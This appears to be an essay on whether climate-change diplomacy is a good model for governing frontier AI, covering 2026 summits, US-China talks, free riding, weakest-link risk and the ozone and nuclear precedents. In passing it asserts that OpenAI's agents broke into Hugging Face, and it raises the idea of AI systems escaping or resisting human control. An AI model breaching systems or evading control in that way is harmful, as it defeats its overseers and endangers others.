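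Development and wider access to AI took up much of the agenda at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China, but its commitments were voluntary. Safety was still discussed at these meetings, but it had become one subject among many. Bengio's group timed an edition of its report for each of them, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) presented the latest as a contribution to the Delhi discussions. Climate negotiators also argue about money and development, but the UNFCCC commits them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate, and that commitment still applies if a host renames the conference.

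### Agreements in late 2026

The most important talks at the end of 2026 are between the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the leading models. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in a written statement.

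Andy Burnham wants a wider agreement from the G20 in 2027. He proposed the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, and the Prime Minister's Office set out its four subjects in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China, but it cannot make binding law, and the compact is still only a proposal.

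No binding agreement on AI has the near-universal membership of the UNFCCC. The closest in form is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it and, like the UNFCCC, is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves much of the detail for later. But it exempts national security, lets each state decide how to apply its principles to private companies, and does not include China. The EU's AI Act is also binding and covers the most capable models, but it is the law of one bloc and applies to foreign developers only when they do business there.

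## How far does AI risk resemble climate change?

The King's two sentences at Bletchley were too short to be a full argument, but with the reason he gave for acting internationally, they suggest one. As a list of premises, it would be:

1. Advanced AI can do harm across borders.
2. No country can prevent that harm alone.
3. Countries that face such a harm should act together.
4. Climate cooperation shows them how.

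The first three premises hold up fairly well for frontier AI. The fourth is much weaker.

### Do countries need to act together?

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Texas warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne from Dhaka does. Many AI harms, by contrast, stay within one country. If a government uses a biased system to decide welfare claims, its own residents suffer, and its own courts and parliament can fix the problem. But the Bletchley summit was about frontier AI, whose worst risks do cross borders. An attacker can use an AI system against computers in almost any country, and a virus designed with AI's help would spread like any other. The first premise is therefore true of the dangers that governments met at Bletchley to discuss, but less true of some that the King listed, such as threats to privacy.

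The second premise is weaker for AI than for the climate. No government could stop global warming by itself, since even China produces only about a third of emissions. The United States has much more control over frontier AI, because Nvidia and most of the leading developers are American, and a sceptic could argue that the world needs a good American law more than a treaty. The premise still holds, because American law doesn't govern what Chinese developers do in China and export controls only slow them down. But the American and Chinese governments could do most of what is needed between them.

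*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) challenges the third premise. It accepts that diplomacy is prudent but argues that the United States should put most of its effort into governing AI at home, because international institutions are weakening and countries will resist outside control of such a foundational technology. If a chance for an international agreement comes, a country with working rules of its own will be better placed to take it. Putting domestic rules first is good advice, but a government that fears losing a race may refuse to restrain its own companies until it knows that its rival will do the same, in which case domestic rules have to wait for diplomacy.

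### What the two problems share

With both AI and climate change, people can profit from an activity while others bear much of the risk. A power company sells electricity while its emissions warm the planet for everyone, and an AI company can earn money from a model that endangers people who never used it.

This leads countries to free ride. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes free riding as the fundamental problem of treaties on global public goods, because every country benefits from each contribution, even if it makes none itself, and no world government can force it to contribute. With AI, the contribution might be six months of extra testing. A rival that skips the tests gets some of the added safety and also wins the customers.

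The incentives differ, though, because most of the damage from a country's emissions falls on other countries, while an AI system that escaped control in California would probably endanger California first. If the American and Chinese governments both believed this, each would want to be careful as long as the other was. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar change in climate policy, from a prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, to a coordination problem, in which each country is willing to do its part if most others do theirs. Coordination problems are easier to solve, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to take the danger from AI seriously.

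The damage may also be permanent, and nobody knows exactly how much risk is too much. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) warns that every fraction of a degree above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost and ocean currents. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and people might never regain control of an AI system that could resist them. This is a good reason to act on both problems before the evidence is complete.

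### Where they differ

Governments adopted the UNFCCC in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, and the basic problem of climate change stayed the same in between. AI has changed faster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than four years after the company released ChatGPT. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds useful models in climate policy but says AI may need new kinds of institution, because it moves faster, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately.

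The point about diverse actors is debatable. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, whereas perhaps a dozen companies train frontier AI. This should make an agreement easier, for the same reason that Charles thought a few large airports could change aviation. But the advantage may not last, because other developers learn to produce the same capabilities more cheaply, and some publish their models' weights for anyone to run.

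Climate negotiators can also add up countries' pledges in a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and see how far short they fall. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The amount of computation is useful for deciding which models to examine, but it doesn't measure danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and two models of the same size can behave very differently.

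Experts disagree more about AI, too. Climate scientists argue over how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but hardly any doubt that it causes warming. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear that people could lose control of AI, while Yann LeCun has long dismissed the idea. Governments can cooperate against cyber-attacks without settling that dispute. Even agreement among experts may not achieve much. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls climate change "a stark warning" because action remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

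Military rivalry is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Governments fear that if they restrain their AI development, rivals will use more advanced AI to defeat them in a war. A country that cuts its emissions may lose some industry to its neighbours, but it seldom fears military defeat as a result. Restraint is also harder to check for AI, because satellites can see a power station, while a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

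### Hinton's objection

Hinton compared the two problems six months before the King did. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, which he also called a huge risk. He said the remedy for climate change was easy to recommend, because "you just stop burning carbon", but that for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (The Star, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). Fortune (2023) listed the dangers he had in mind, including machines that take over and people who use AI to divide society.

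Geoffrey Hinton does not seem to have withdrawn the remark, but in August 2025 he proposed a possible remedy, that developers give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. He argued that a mother and baby are a rare case of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one influence it. He said he did not know how to build such an instinct into AI, so his original point stands.

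One could reply that "just stop training more powerful models" is as simple an instruction as "just stop burning carbon", though both are very hard to get people to follow. People who give up coal can get electricity from the sun and wind, but nobody knows how to provide all the benefits of more powerful AI without the danger. Hinton's objection therefore makes AI safety research more urgent, but it doesn't give governments a reason to act separately.

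### What if one developer refuses?

In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems by whose efforts determine the outcome. The outcome of an aggregate-effort problem depends on everyone's combined efforts, while that of a weakest-link problem depends on whoever does least.

Climate change is an aggregate-effort problem. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their refusal to cooperate to matter much. Eradicating a disease, by contrast, is a weakest-link problem. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* notes that the disease might still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people around him.

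An invented example shows why the distinction matters for AI. If ten countries emit equal amounts of greenhouse gas and nine stop, emissions fall by 90 per cent. Now suppose that ten AI developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 40 per cent, because the chance that all ten avoid causing one is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. If nine become perfectly safe, the chance of disaster falls to 5 per cent. The other rows of the table show what happens when one developer is much more dangerous than the rest.

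| Invented case | Before anyone acts | After nine of the ten act |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal emitters | 100% of emissions | 10% of emissions |
| Ten developers, each with a 5% risk | 40% chance of disaster | 5% |
| Nine developers with a 5% risk, one with 50% | 68% | 50% |
| Nine developers with a 5% risk, one certain to cause a disaster | 100% | 100% |

AI risk resembles climate change in the second row, where each developer's caution helps. In the last row it is a pure weakest-link problem, and nine careful developers achieve nothing. In the third row, which falls between these two, governments would do better to concentrate on the most dangerous developer than to seek small improvements from all ten. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and people's views on this affect how much they expect from an agreement that leaves some countries out.

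The example leaves out time. A developer with a 5 per cent yearly risk has about a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster within ten years, so the last developer matters a lot even in the second row. The example also leaves out defence. Nine careful developers might find and repair security flaws before the tenth developer's system could exploit them, so their work could still help.

Safety research fits a third type in Barrett's scheme, the single best effort, in which one country can supply something that benefits everyone. Anomaly's example is a system for diverting an asteroid. If one laboratory found a reliable way to control powerful AI and published it, every other developer could use it, though some might choose not to.

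### Has climate cooperation worked?

The fourth premise depends on the record of climate agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions, but only for 38 of the wealthiest countries. Anomaly summarises Barrett's criticism that this gave more than 150 other countries a reason to free ride and gave the wealthy countries little assurance that their own cuts would solve the problem. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes Røgeberg and colleagues, who called the protocol "a largely ineffective treaty". Governments failed to agree on a successor at five annual conferences in a row, from Copenhagen in 2009 to Warsaw in 2013.

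Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chose its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The Kyoto Protocol had stricter rules but imposed duties on fewer countries. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same trade-off, and in a weakest-link problem they would need both strict rules and full participation.

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges with the agreed temperature goals. The latest edition came out on 21 October 2026, and its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that it is too late to hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. On the best remaining path, warming would probably peak at 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent from 2025 levels by 2035 and remove roughly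 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges would cut emissions by only 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), the world is heading for 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

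The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the UNFCCC on 27 February 2027, according to two formal notices from the United Nations, *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026). Although it was still a party to the UNFCCC, it sent no official delegation to COP31. American lawmakers and governors went anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). To rejoin Paris, a future president would first have to bring the country back into the UNFCCC.

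UNEP partly blames the American withdrawal for a worse outlook than last year's, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*, an Associated Press report. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a reprint of an Inside Climate News article, put the effect of American withdrawal and policy changes at about 0.1°C. The damage is serious but limited, as one would expect in an aggregate-effort problem, where everyone else's work still counts. If one of the two leading AI powers left an AI treaty, the damage could be far greater.

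People draw two lessons from this record. One is that governments should avoid copying it, because after more than thirty years of negotiations, emissions in 2025 were still 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as the year before. The other is that warming would have been worse without the negotiations. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8 per cent a year after that, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced them. In 2025 it credited the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projections of future warming (Balkan Green Energy News, *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, 2025). Those projections were roughly 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement.

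Both readings are reasonable, although nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the treaties and how much from the falling price of solar panels, which national subsidies helped bring down. The pessimistic reading matters more for AI. Partial success is valuable for climate change because every tenth of a degree counts, but it is much less valuable if the danger is a single disaster that one developer can cause. Cheap solar power also gave countries a selfish reason to cut emissions. AI has no equivalent yet, such as a safer kind of system that is also cheaper and more capable than its rivals.

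*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a narrower lesson from climate change. In a table of what AI governance could learn from other fields, it suggests basing policy on forward-looking science and updating the rules continually. This is sensible, but better science alone would not have stopped countries from free riding under Kyoto.

### The ozone treaty and nuclear inspection

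The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. Countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Once enough countries had signed, members restricted trade with those that stayed out. Anomaly explains that this dealt with free riding and reassured each member that others would take part. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the trade rules discouraged companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty.

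Unlike the climate comparison, the Montreal Protocol therefore shows how an agreement can make staying out more expensive than joining. Members of an AI agreement might do the same by refusing to sell the most advanced AI chips, which few companies can make, to countries that rejected its safety rules. This would work badly against China, which is building its own chip industry. The protocol also had advantages that AI lacks, including strong scientific agreement and affordable substitutes for CFCs. The *AI Risk Spectrum* recommends copying the protocol's financial help for poorer countries, which made joining more attractive to them.

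Nuclear inspection is a better guide to military rivalry. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material. Countries that distrust one another can use such a system because they don't have to rely on promises. Ian Hogarth made a similar point at Bletchley when he mentioned the nuclear industry as a precedent. For AI, inspectors might track large stocks of chips and check what data centres are using them for.

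Nuclear-style inspection would be harder to apply to AI. Uranium is hard to enrich and inspectors can weigh it, while a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives. Even for nuclear weapons, inspectors can give warning but cannot stop a determined government. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also reports the objection that countries do not agree on AI's risks the way they agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

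The same review describes several proposals to combine IPCC-style scientific assessments with nuclear-style inspections and other functions. Such a combination suits AI better than the climate approach alone. But inspectors would need permission from the American and Chinese governments to enter the most important data centres, and neither has agreed.
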